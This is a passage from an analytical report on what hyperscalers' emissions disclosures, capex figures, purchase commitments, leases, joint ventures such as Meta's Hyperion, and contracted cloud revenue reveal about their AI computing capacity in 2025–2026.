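Amazon's figure includes warehouses and other assets unrelated to computing, though data centers seem to dominate its recent construction. In 2025, it built 39 data centers and 14 warehouses and other operations buildings with lower-carbon concrete, but these counts exclude anything it built with ordinary concrete.

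Google reports emissions from capital goods and from customers' use of its devices as a single figure, 8.98 million tonnes, "for business confidentiality purposes". Alphabet adds that the devices are not a material part of its Scope 3 total. If "not material" means less than 5% of that total, a common rule of thumb, capital goods emissions are between 8.2 and 9.0 million tonnes, about the same as Microsoft's.

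Data center construction produced about 2.3 million tonnes of Google's emissions in 2025, according to theheartoftech's *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*. That would be roughly a quarter of the combined category, with servers and other hardware making up most of the rest. The hardware portion is more useful for counting chips because a company can put up buildings years before it fills them, but none of the three companies reports it separately in its main emissions table.

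#### What the estimates start from

Whether capital goods emissions add anything to capital spending depends on how a company calculates them. The simplest way starts from the bill:

Emissions = money spent × average emissions per dollar

Suppose a company spends $3 billion on servers and applies an emissions factor of 0.1 kg per dollar, so it reports 300,000 tonnes. If the supplier then raises its prices by 20%, the company reports 360,000 tonnes for the same number of servers. An analyst who saw capital goods emissions and capex both rise 20% might take one as confirmation of the other, even though both figures came from the same invoices.

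Microsoft calculates 78% of its capital goods emissions using data from suppliers, but many of these estimates still depend on spending. For these, Microsoft multiplies a supplier's emissions per dollar of revenue by what it paid that supplier. Where it has no supplier data, it uses British industry averages published in 2014, adjusted for inflation and exchange rates.

Microsoft estimates emissions from its servers with life-cycle models, which use a machine's design and materials. It models a sample of the hardware and extends the results to the rest. Google uses similar models for the components that cause most of its hardware emissions, and it estimates construction emissions partly from floor area. These methods start from physical equipment, so they could provide evidence at least partly independent of the companies' financial accounts, but neither company publishes the equipment counts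 behind them. Google also estimates emissions from spending for components it hasn't modeled, and only about 7% of its capital goods emissions are based on data from suppliers.

In a rough check using Microsoft's figures, growth in capital goods emissions was a poor predictor of growth in electricity use the following year. Capital goods emissions rose 25% in the year to June 2023, and electricity use rose 27% in the year to June 2024. Emissions growth then slowed to 5% in the year to June 2024, but electricity use still rose 24% in the year to June 2025.

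A change of method may explain part of the slowdown. Microsoft began using the life-cycle models for servers in the year to June 2024. It says it has updated the supplier data behind earlier years, but it doesn't mention recalculating those years' server emissions with the new models. Five years of data are too few to settle the question. The 44% rise is good evidence that Microsoft bought and built much more than before, but its stock of chips may have grown by a very different percentage.

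### Competing totals

Google's Scope 3 emissions for 2025 total 15.9 million tonnes in the inventory that Ernst & Young reviewed and 11.6 million in the footprint Google measures against its climate targets. News reports usually quote growth rates based on the smaller footprint, such as the 18% rise in the company's total emissions.

ESG Dive gives three reasons for the gap of 4.3 million tonnes. The headline footprint leaves out some food and other purchases that Google considers peripheral or hard to influence. It also subtracts clean-power certificates that Google buys to cover part of its suppliers' electricity, and certificates for sustainable aviation fuel. All of Google's purchased goods and services produced only 4.0 million tonnes in the reviewed inventory, so the certificates must account for at least 0.3 million tonnes of the gap, and probably more.

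The certificates that cover suppliers' electricity matter most for estimating computing power. If Google buys them for a chip factory, its headline footprint falls even though the factory made just as many chips. Growth in the headline footprint could then understate growth in hardware purchases, for the same reason that market-based Scope 2 emissions understate growth in electricity use.

Including direct emissions and market-based electricity, Google's headline footprint totals 14.5 million tonnes and its reviewed inventory totals 18.8 million. Using location-based instead of market-based electricity raises the inventory total to 31.2 million. All three totals are for the same year, and the largest is more than twice the smallest.

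Microsoft also has two totals, 21.1 million tonnes under the Protocol's rules and 20.3 million under its own criteria. About 86% of the difference comes from the electricity that customers' Xbox consoles and Surface computers use, because Microsoft's criteria subtract renewable electricity from those emissions. Almost none of the difference comes from data centers. The 25% rise in emissions that Trellis reports matches Microsoft's criteria, while the rise under the Protocol's rules is 27%.

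### The Scope 2 revision

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is revising its Scope 2 standard. Companies can currently match a year's electricity use with a year's certificates, so solar power generated at noon can offset electricity used at midnight. The proposed rules would require certificates to come from the same hour as the electricity use and from plants that can supply the same area.

The GHG Protocol published a summary of responses to its first public consultation in July 2026, according to Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026). It planned a second consultation for later that year and expected to publish the new standard in 2027.

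Hourly matching would tie the 100 MW site's reported emissions more closely to its load. Suppose its operator buys the output of a solar farm that generates 300 MW for eight hours a day. The farm produces 2,400 MWh a day, as much as the site uses, so under annual matching the site's emissions are zero. Under hourly matching, the farm covers the site's 100 MW for eight hours, or 800 MWh, and the surplus doesn't count. The other 1,600 MWh a day produce 233,600 tonnes of emissions a year. If the operator doubles both the load and the solar farm, annual matching still gives zero, while hourly matching gives 467,200 tonnes. Batteries would weaken this link between load and emissions by moving the surplus into the night.

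Google's clean electricity figures for 2025 vary with the accounting rules. Google matched 100% of its electricity with renewable power by counting purchases anywhere in the world. Its regional schedule assigns renewable electricity to 83% of consumption, and to only 15% in Asia-Pacific. The share was about 65% by Google's round-the-clock measure, which also counts other carbon-free sources such as nuclear power.

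That last percentage barely changed from 66% in 2024, while electricity use rose 37%, so even a strict matching rate reveals little about load. The underlying megawatt-hours would be far more useful. If companies published hourly consumption for each grid, outsiders could see where they were adding computers and roughly when they switched them on. Companies would need this data, or estimates of it, to comply with the new rules, but they might publish only the resulting emissions. Separate requirements from the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate goals, will make major electricity users disclose how closely they match renewable generation hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026).

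The argument over the revision is about climate policy. *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight You've Never Heard* (Worland, 2026) describes the underlying question as who is responsible for each ton of carbon. Supporters of hourly matching want a company's claims to reflect the power available when and where it uses electricity. They also expect the rule to favor geothermal plants, nuclear plants and energy storage, which can supply electricity when solar and wind farms can't.

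Opponents of local matching argue that it would give a buyer no credit for a new wind farm on a distant, coal-heavy grid, even though the farm may reduce emissions more there than on the buyer's own grid. Local matching is also difficult where little clean power is for sale. Google can't find enough renewable electricity near some of its facilities, so it buys surplus from regions where it is abundant. Amazon buys certificates from other places when local purchases aren't feasible.

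Hourly matching needs certificates that record when a plant generated the electricity. Google began using these "granular certificates" in 2025, and *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes the company's efforts to expand their use. They are still scarce, and Google's sustainability chief, Kate Brandt, told Trellis that the market would take time to grow (*Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*). If companies can't find enough of them when the new standard takes effect, their market-based emissions could jump as Microsoft's did, even if their computers use the same amount of electricity.

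## Capital spending in securities filings

The four companies spent about $410 billion on property and equipment in 2025 and plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, much of it on accelerators and the buildings that house them. They report this spending each quarter in a Form 10-Q and each year in a longer Form 10-K. The dollar amounts depend on accounting rules as well as on how many chips a company buys, and capital spending is only one of several lines in which a new server appears.

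### One server order in the accounts

Suppose a company orders $1.2 billion of servers in January, receives them in April, pays for them in July and switches them on at the start of October. The table shows, in billions of dollars, where the order would appear. The last two columns give amounts for the quarter, and the others give balances at the end of the quarter.

| Quarter | Event | Purchase commitments | Owned, not yet in service | Delivered, not yet paid for | Cash paid | Depreciation |
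|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Order | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| April to June | Delivery | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| July to September | Payment | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| October to December | Switched on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

An order for servers first appears as a purchase commitment, a promise to pay for something not yet delivered. Companies describe these commitments in the notes to their accounts, not on the balance sheet. On delivery, the company records the servers as property, usually under "construction in progress", which Alphabet calls "assets not yet in service". Any unpaid amount appears in a short list below the cash flow statement.

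The payment in July counts as a purchase of property and equipment, which is what most people mean by capex. Depreciation spreads the cost over the years the company expects to use the servers, and it starts only when they are ready for use. Over six years, it comes to $200 million a year, or $50 million a quarter.

In this example, the commitment appears two quarters before the capex and three quarters before the depreciation. The gaps at a real company can be large. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to June lists $29.1 billion of property and equipment the company had received but not paid for, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Alphabet paid $132.4 billion for property and equipment over those 12 months. Adding the $18.5 billion rise in unpaid bills gives $150.9 billion of equipment and building work received, 14% more than the amount paid.

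Much of what Alphabet buys does not enter service right away. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) puts Alphabet's assets not yet in service at $145.3 billion at the end of September 2026, more than the $132.0 billion the company had paid for property and equipment since January. These assets make up roughly 40% of all its property by value. Most of them are technical infrastructure, a category that includes both data centers and the machines inside them, so an outsider can't tell how much is chips waiting for a building and how much is half-finished buildings.

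Depreciation should track equipment in use more closely than capex does, because it starts later. In the quarter to September, Alphabet's depreciation rose 49% from a year earlier and its capex rose 114% (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). But depreciation misses servers that are still running after the company has written off their full cost.

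Annual reports usually divide property by type. Meta's has a line for "servers and network assets", and Microsoft's has one for "computer equipment and software". Both lines combine accelerators with storage and ordinary servers.

### Spending and guidance

The table gives each company's own headline measure of capex, in billions of dollars. Microsoft's figures are sums of its quarterly figures, so that they cover the same calendar years as the other companies' figures.

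| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 77.7 | 128.3 | About 220 |
| Alphabet | 52.5 | 91.4 | 195 to 205 |
| Microsoft | 75.6 | 118.0 | About 170 |
| Meta | 39.2 | 72.2 | Up to 145 |

In the quarter to September 2026, Amazon spent $75.9 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion and Microsoft $45.2 billion. Meta's guidance in the table is the upper figure that Fortune reported in October 2026.

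Amazon's guidance is hard to reconcile with its recent spending. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's October earnings call, reports that Amazon kept its capital spending forecast of about $220 billion for 2026 and expects to spend significantly more in 2027. In the twelve months to September, Amazon generated $168.3 billion of cash from its operations and had a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion, so its capital spending must have been $210.7 billion. A little under $40 billion of that fell in the last quarter of 2025, which leaves about $172 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Amazon will therefore exceed its forecast unless its spending falls to about $48 billion in the fourth quarter, over a third less than in the third.

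Alphabet has the opposite problem. Rijo calculates that it needs to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan. Even the lower figure would exceed its record third-quarter spending by 23%.

Microsoft expects capital spending of more than $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and about $170 billion for the year (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). It had earlier forecast $175 billion. The year must be the calendar year, since Microsoft's fiscal 2026 ended in June.

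### Four definitions of capex

The companies count finance leases differently in their capex figures. Accounting rules treat a finance lease much like a purchase, so the asset appears on the tenant's balance sheet. Suppose each company took a $10 billion data center on a ten-year finance lease. Microsoft would add about $10 billion to its capex when the lease began. Meta, which counts principal repayments, would add an average of $1 billion a year. Amazon and Alphabet would add nothing to their headline figures, which cover only cash paid to buy property and equipment.

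The capex Microsoft reports can differ greatly from the cash it pays. In the quarter to September 2025, it reported capex of $34.9 billion but paid $19.4 billion in cash for property and equipment. Finance leases made up $11.1 billion of the difference, and the rest came mostly from the delay between delivery and payment. A year later, the cash figure grew faster than capex. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributed this to the timing of payments and a smaller share of finance leases. Microsoft's cash figure is therefore the better one for comparisons with Alphabet, though it leaves out the leased data centers.

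The choice between fiscal and calendar years also matters when spending grows this fast. Microsoft's capex was $88.2 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended in June, and $118.0 billion in calendar 2025. Comparing the fiscal figure with the other companies' 2025 totals understates Microsoft's spending by a quarter.

Amazon's capital spending total includes its warehouses, delivery network and satellites. Most of the planned $220 billion goes to AWS, but AWS's share could be anywhere from just over $110 billion to nearly the full amount. Amazon also subtracts what it receives from selling property and from incentives.

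Capex excludes chips that a company makes to sell. Google sells complete TPU systems to some customers and holds the unsold hardware as inventory, together with its Pixel phones and other devices. Rijo reports that this inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September 2026. Excluding it makes sense when counting the chips Google owns and uses, but an analyst who estimates that count from TPU production has to subtract the chips Google sells. The same problem could soon arise with Amazon, which plans to offer Trainium outside AWS by the end of 2027.

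### Purchase commitments

Purchase commitments could be the earliest sign of new computing power, but the companies count them in very different ways. Sean takes these figures from their filings for the end of September 2026.

| Company | Commitments | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924.4 billion | Supply agreements, open purchase orders, energy and content |
| Meta | $454.5 billion | Contracts it can't cancel, including rented cloud computing, servers and energy |
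| Amazon | $159.6 billion | Agreements to acquire property and equipment |
| Microsoft | No total | None |

Amazon lists another $94.8 billion for energy, digital content and software. All three companies report leases that haven't begun separately.

If a contract's price or quantity can vary, Alphabet reports the maximum commitment, while Amazon and Meta report the minimum. For a contract to buy between 100,000 and 200,000 servers at $30,000 each, Alphabet would report $6 billion, and Amazon and Meta would report $3 billion.

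Amazon also leaves out ordinary orders that it can generally cancel, which seems to exclude most of its spending. Its firm agreements to acquire property and equipment total $14.0 billion for the last quarter of 2026, 18% of what it spent in the previous quarter. For 2027 they total $63.9 billion, although Amazon expects its capex that year to be well above $220 billion. The January order in the example might never appear among Amazon's commitments, in which case outsiders would first see it when it is delivered or paid for.

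Alphabet's total for purchase commitments is more inclusive but covers a long period. *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (Chang, 2026) puts it at $811 billion at the end of June. *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速！* (智通财经, 2026) reports that it rose by almost $500 billion in three months. Alphabet's supply agreements reserve manufacturing capacity through 2032, and some of its energy contracts run until 2054, so the increase can't all be equipment it was about to install.

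The part due within twelve months is more useful for a near-term estimate. It rose 6%, from $200.7 billion at the end of June to $213.4 billion at the end of September, while the total rose 14%. The near-term figure still includes video rights, electricity and parts for TPUs that Google will sell.

Adding a company's commitments to its planned capex would count some equipment twice, because an order moves from commitments to capex as the supplier delivers and the company pays. Commitments may also cover other companies' equipment. Meta's include computing it will rent from cloud providers, which buy the chips themselves.

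### Chips, buildings and gigawatts on earnings calls

Executives sometimes divide capital spending into short-lived assets, mainly chips and servers, and long-lived ones such as land and buildings. This split is the most useful detail they give for estimating computing power, because the same total can include more or less spending on chips and servers.

About three-quarters of Microsoft's capex in the quarter to September 2026 went on short-lived assets, mostly processors, according to 陆. 财联社 puts the share at about 66% in the previous three quarters and 50% in the quarter to September 2025. Total capex rose 30% over the year, from $34.9 billion to $45.2 billion. Given those shares, spending on short-lived assets nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion, while spending on long-lived assets fell by about a third, from $17 billion to $11 billion.

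Microsoft may have been filling buildings it had already built or leased. Fewer large leases may also have begun that quarter, since its finance leases are mainly for data centers and count as long-lived. Either way, anyone looking only at the 30% rise would have greatly underestimated the growth in equipment spending.

Companies divide their capital spending into different categories. On its October 2025 call, Alphabet said about 60% of its capital spending went to servers and 40% to data centers and networking equipment. Networking equipment wears out much sooner than a building, so Alphabet's 40% isn't equivalent to Microsoft's long-lived share.

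Some executives also say how much power capacity their companies have added. Jassy told investors in October 2025 that Amazon had added more than 3.8 GW in twelve months, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in January 2026 that his company had added nearly 1 GW in a single quarter. These figures are a closer measure of computing power than spending is, but they don't show how much of the new capacity already has chips in it. Building counts are even less useful, because the 24 data centers Microsoft added in the quarter to September 2026 could be small sites or could total several gigawatts.

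None of these remarks commits a company to anything. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results release contains no forecast and refers investors to the earnings call. Alphabet warns in its filing that actual results may differ materially from its forecasts, which it doesn't commit to updating unless the law requires it.

Capital spending forecasts can be too high or too low. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in a quarter for which it had forecast more than $50 billion. It made that forecast about a month into the quarter and still fell more than 9% short. Amazon began 2026 with a plan to spend $200 billion, then raised it by a tenth in July, according to D'Innocenzio.

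Statements about the past deserve more trust because American securities law forbids executives from knowingly misleading investors. But "short-lived asset" isn't a category in the accounting rules, so a company can decide what to include and stop reporting the figure at any time.

### Server lifetimes

A company chooses how many years to spread a server's cost over, based on how long it expects to use the machine. Annual depreciation is the cost divided by that number of years, assuming the server will be worth nothing at the end. For the $1.2 billion order, the yearly charge is $240 million over five years, $218 million over five and a half, and $200 million over six. Moving from six years to five lowers annual profit before tax by $40 million while the servers are in use, though the company has the same number of chips and paid the same amount for them.

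In January 2025, Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. It expected the change to reduce its 2025 operating income by about $0.7 billion. That month, Meta lengthened the expected life of most of its servers and network equipment to five and a half years, which it expected to cut its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. In July 2026, Microsoft lengthened its assumed data center lifetimes, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026).

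These changes affect estimates of how much equipment is running that are based on depreciation. Multiplying a year's depreciation by the assumed lifetime gives the equipment's original cost. If a company reports $10 billion of annual depreciation on its servers, the servers cost $50 billion at a five-year life and $60 billion at six. An analyst who missed a change from five years to six would underestimate the stock by a sixth. Lengthening the assumed lifetime may even reduce depreciation while the company is adding servers.

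The assumed lifetime also doesn't show how long the chips last, because a company can keep using a server after fully depreciating it, or retire it early and take the remaining cost as a charge. Early retirement makes depreciation jump while the number of working machines falls.

### Capex as an early signal

The main argument for using capex is that companies publish it sooner than their electricity use. Microsoft published its capex for the quarter to September 2026, part of its fiscal 2027, on 28 October. If it keeps to its recent schedule, it will publish its electricity use for that fiscal year in July 2028. Google should publish its 2026 electricity total in mid-2027. Amazon doesn't publish an electricity total in its main reports, so capex is one of the few regular figures available for it.

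Quarterly figures also let outsiders see a change of direction within months, sooner than annual documents could. Alphabet's capital spending rose in each of the four quarters to September 2026, and year-over-year growth stayed between 95% and 114%.

Growth in capex and growth in electricity use are not directly comparable, because capex measures what a company adds in a year and electricity use reflects everything it runs. If a company with $100 billion of equipment spends $20 billion one year and $40 billion the next, its capex doubles, but its stock of equipment grows by only a third in the second year, before subtracting retired equipment. The latest reporting years show a similar gap between the two growth rates.

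| Company and year | Growth in capex | Growth in electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | 74% | 37% |
| Meta, 2025 | 84% | 35% |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 58% | 24% |

In all three cases, electricity use grew between 40% and 50% as fast as capex. Three cases are too few to support a forecasting rule, and some of the equipment bought in those years didn't start running until later.

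Rising prices make it harder to infer the number of chips from capex. Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets in the latest quarter included higher memory and storage costs, as 陆 notes, but the company didn't say how much they added. If servers cost 20% more than a year earlier, the 94% rise in that spending would have bought only 62% more servers. Capex could therefore overstate growth in the number of servers, but it could still understate growth in computing power because newer chips usually do more calculations per dollar.

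Prepayments can make capex rise before equipment arrives. If the company in the example had paid half the price when it ordered, $600 million might have appeared as capex in the first quarter, before any server arrived. Spending would then seem to slow in the quarter when the company paid the rest, even if deliveries were steady. Suppliers are more likely to ask for deposits when chips are scarce, which is also when outsiders most want to know who is getting them. Some buyers offer other security instead. Alphabet backs its long-term supply agreements with $4.5 billion of standby letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay if Alphabet doesn't.

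The companies don't separate spending on AI from spending on other computing, which is harder to work around. Microsoft's $34 billion of spending on short-lived assets covers ordinary processors, memory and storage as well as accelerators, as does Alphabet's spending on servers. If accelerators and the equipment around them made up 50% to 90% of Microsoft's amount, the company spent $17 billion to $31 billion on them in the quarter. Those percentages are assumptions, and nothing in Microsoft's quarterly results would narrow the range.

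## Rented capacity, joint ventures and double counting

Capital spending leaves out computing that a hyperscaler uses but someone else paid for. If a landlord builds a data center and Microsoft fills it with its own servers, Microsoft's capital spending includes the servers but not the building. If Microsoft rents the servers as well, the whole cost appears in another company's accounts.

| Arrangement | Who pays for the building | Who buys the chips | Where the hyperscaler reports it |
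|---|---|---|---|
| Finance lease on a building | Landlord | Hyperscaler | Lease liability; some companies also count it in capex |
| Operating lease on a building | Landlord | Hyperscaler | Lease liability and running costs, never capex |
| Joint venture that owns the building | The venture's partners and lenders | Hyperscaler | An investment and a lease |
| Computing bought as a service | Supplier or its landlord | Supplier | Running costs, or a lease if the customer controls particular machines |

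Leased data centers probably use about half of Microsoft's electricity, so the missing buildings are not a minor detail.

### How a lease drops out of capex

A lease counts as a finance lease if it meets any of several tests. One is whether the lease covers most of the building's remaining life, which companies commonly take to mean at least 75%. Another is whether the rent is worth nearly as much as the building. A lease that meets none of the tests is an operating lease. It still goes on the balance sheet once it begins, but the rent is recorded as a running cost.

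A company's estimate of how long a building will last can therefore change its capex. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a building expected to last 15 years, but only 60% of the life of one expected to last 25. Microsoft raised its estimate from 15 to 25 years in July 2026. PYMNTS reports that its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that more of its future data center leases would be operating leases. Microsoft had not changed its underlying investment plans, but the longer estimate cut its expected capex for calendar 2026 from about $190 billion to about $175 billion, according to BTW Media.

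The new assumption took effect at the start of the quarter to September 2026. In that quarter, Microsoft's spending on long-lived assets was about a third lower than a year earlier. Some of the drop may come from leaving out leases that would have counted as capex under the old assumption. Leaving them out would also raise the share of capex going to chips and servers, even if Microsoft bought no more of them.

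Amazon's *Commitments and Contingencies* note for the end of 2025 lists $106.9 billion of payments due on operating leases and $14.9 billion on finance leases. But Amazon also rents warehouses and shops, and the note doesn't separate those leases from data center leases.

### Leases signed but not yet begun

A lease begins when the landlord hands over the building, which can be years after the tenant signs. Until then, the lease stays off the balance sheet, and the company reports only the total future payments in a note. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) puts these payments at about $1,304 billion for the four hyperscalers and Oracle, another large cloud company. The table shows the latest available figure from each of the four hyperscalers' own filings.

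| Company | Date | Leases not yet begun |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 30 September 2026 | $355.7 billion |
| Microsoft | 30 June 2026 | $329.1 billion |
| Alphabet | 30 September 2026 | $130.5 billion |
| Amazon | 31 December 2025 | $96.4 billion |

Subtraction gives rough updates for the two older figures. 中财网's *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026) puts the five-company total at about $1.09 trillion in the summer, including $260 billion at Oracle. Subtracting the other four companies' figures leaves about $137 billion for Amazon. If Amazon and Oracle stayed at those levels until the autumn, Sean's total leaves about $420 billion for Microsoft.

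Meta's figure has grown fastest. It was about $104 billion at the end of 2025, judging by the increase reported in The Business Times' *Meta, Microsoft lead US$850 billion boom in data centre leases* (2026), and it more than tripled in nine months. Microsoft's rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in the year to June 2026.

These sums are hard to convert into computing power because they depend heavily on lease length. At the same annual rent, a 20-year lease counts for twice as much as a 10-year lease on an identical building. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) gives lease terms ranging from just over a year to 30 years, with start dates up to 2036. The notes also add up future rent without discounting it. Rent of $100 million a year for 20 years counts as $2 billion, but at a 5% discount rate the liability would be about $1.25 billion when the lease began.

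Annual rent is a better guide to size, where a company gives enough detail to work it out. BTW Media reports that in July 2026 Meta signed about $68 billion of data center leases, which run for 18 to 20 years and begin in 2027 and 2028. That is roughly $3.6 billion a year. The leases account for most of the $77 billion increase in Meta's total that quarter. Amazon publishes its expected payments by year, and 64% of the $96.4 billion falls after 2030.

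Microsoft discloses much less about its leases. It expects them to begin between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2034, but doesn't disclose the landlords, the locations, the power capacity or how much of the total depends on conditions that might not be met.

The lease notes are still a useful early sign of chip purchases. A tenant that takes over an empty building needs servers for it and usually orders them around the handover date. Adding the whole lease total to capex would be a mistake because much of it is rent for the 2030s and 2040s.

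### Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which could eventually draw up to 5 GW, shows how a company can control a data center while keeping most of the building cost out of its capex. In October 2025 Meta put the land and the unfinished buildings into a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. Meta announced that the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment would cost about $27 billion, which the partners share in proportion to their stakes. The funds paid in about $7 billion at the start, and Meta received about $3 billion of it.

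Beignet Investor, a company on Blue Owl's side of the venture, sold about $27 billion of bonds, so Meta didn't borrow the money itself. S&P rated the bonds A+, a rating that depends heavily on Meta's credit because Meta's rent ultimately repays the bondholders.

Meta agreed to lease all of the buildings for an initial four years each, with options to extend. Because lenders need decades to get their money back, Meta also guaranteed the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than the guaranteed amount, Meta may have to pay the difference, up to a cap. For example, if the guaranteed amount were $20 billion and the campus were worth $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion.

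The project appears in several places in Meta's accounts:

- Construction that Meta paid for before the deal counted as capex at the time.
- Its 20% stake is an investment in another company. Meta judged that it doesn't control the venture, so the venture's buildings and the bonds stay off its balance sheet.
- The rent belongs with leases not yet begun until the venture hands over the buildings, and then becomes an operating lease.
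- The servers are ordinary Meta purchases, so they count as capex in full.

The short lease makes the commitment look small because tenants include an extension in the lease term only if they are reasonably certain to use it. At a hypothetical rent of $3 billion a year, a four-year lease would add $12 billion to Meta's note, while a 20-year lease on the same campus would add $60 billion. Meta includes the guarantee in its lease liability only to the extent that it thinks it will probably have to pay.

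The financing affects estimates based on chip purchases less than its size suggests, because Meta still buys the accelerators. It has more effect on estimates that start from total capex and assume a fixed split between buildings and servers. It could also make Hyperion harder to find in Meta's environmental data. Meta operates the site, so it should report the site's electricity use, but only as part of its single figure for leased data centers.

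Other financing deals cover the chips themselves. In late 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was seeking $20 billion through a separate vehicle that would own the chips and rent them to xAI. If a hyperscaler did the same under an operating lease, its capex would exclude the chips as well as the building.

### Specialist AI cloud suppliers

CoreWeave and Nebius buy accelerators, install them in data centers they own or lease, and rent out the computing power. Hyperscalers are among their largest customers, despite having their own clouds. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's 2024 revenue, according to CoreWeave's March 2025 prospectus. Renting from these companies can be quicker than waiting for a new building.

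The specialists sometimes disclose more than their customers. CoreWeave reported in its prospectus that it had more than 250,000 GPUs and about 360 MW of power in use at the end of 2024. If Microsoft's share of the chips had matched its share of CoreWeave's revenue, it would have had the use of about 155,000 of them. This estimate is crude because prices differ between contracts and chips, but none of the four hyperscalers publishes enough to make even this calculation for its whole fleet.

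Meta told investors in 2025 that computing, both in its own data centers and from outside clouds, would be the biggest cause of its rising expenses in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺总额飙升至8250亿美元 主要投向AI算力与基础设施* (2026) reports that Meta has agreed to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud computing over five years, but that the amount may shrink if the supplier sells the capacity to other customers. An analyst who credited Meta with all of that computing might count some of it again as another customer's.

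A hyperscaler can also rent computing capacity and resell it. Alphabet has told analysts that it uses outside capacity, such as SpaceX's, to serve large cloud customers while its own supply is short (Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026)). Google's cloud revenue then includes work done on chips it does not own.

### The $3 trillion in commitments

In October 2026, Bloomberg calculated that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) divides this into $1.3 trillion of future leases and $1.9 trillion of other orders. A similar count in July came to about $2.4 trillion but left out Oracle. Subtracting only Oracle's $260 billion of leases from the October total leaves at most $2.9 trillion for the other four companies, so their commitments grew by no more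 than about 23%, rather than the 33% found by comparing the two totals directly.

Some of the money has nothing to do with AI. Meta's share includes Reality Labs consumer hardware such as headsets and smart glasses, and the figures for Alphabet and Amazon include payments for content. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) adds that the total excludes existing debt and leases already under way, and that Microsoft's purchase and construction orders date from the end of June. The total therefore measures neither AI spending alone nor everything the companies owe.

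The $3 trillion total also counts some computing twice. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta had agreed to pay Google more than $10 billion over six years for cloud services. For a contract like that, the total includes both Meta's commitment to pay Google and Google's commitments to pay its suppliers for the servers Meta will use.

Alphabet has another $98.5 billion of exposure that fits neither category. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, describes it as backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. Google pays if a tenant fails to. These guarantees help other companies get data centers built, but the computing should be counted under whichever company runs the machines, unless the tenant defaults and Google takes over.

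### Contracted revenue as a sign of demand

Cloud companies report the other side of these contracts as remaining performance obligations, which are revenue that customers have contracted for but the supplier hasn't yet earned. Suppose a customer agrees to pay $6 billion for six years of computing, in equal yearly amounts. The supplier reports $6 billion at the start, $5 billion a year later, and nothing at the end. Customers who pay as they go, without a long commitment, barely affect the figure.

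At the end of September 2026 the balance was $578 billion at Amazon, mostly for AWS (EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026)), and Alphabet's revenue backlog was $567.7 billion. These amounts suggest that both companies will need much more computing. They don't show how much Google needs for search or for training its own models, and such balances are of little use for Meta, which has built its data centers mainly for its own products.

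A balance of $60 billion could mean $20 billion of computing a year for three years or $6 billion a year for ten, depending on the length of the contracts.

A few AI developers account for much of the total. Microsoft's balance was $392 billion in the autumn of 2025, and OpenAI then committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, according to VectorShift. In January 2026 Microsoft put its balance at $625 billion and OpenAI's share at about 45%, or roughly $280 billion. By then OpenAI had also agreed to pay AWS $38 billion and CoreWeave up to $22.4 billion, and had reportedly signed a $300 billion contract with Oracle. With the $250 billion for Azure, these commitments total about $610 billion, compared with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion.

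These contracts cover different computing capacity, so adding them up isn't in itself double counting. But they all depend on OpenAI's ability to raise money and find users. If OpenAI had to renegotiate, several suppliers' balances could fall together, so the balances aren't independent signs of demand. Chips already installed could serve other customers, so the effect would be greater on buildings and orders that suppliers could still delay.

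Some suppliers partly own their customers. Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake, though this is only 3% of the backlog. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, so some of the money behind these contracts may have come from the suppliers themselves.

### One chain of contracts

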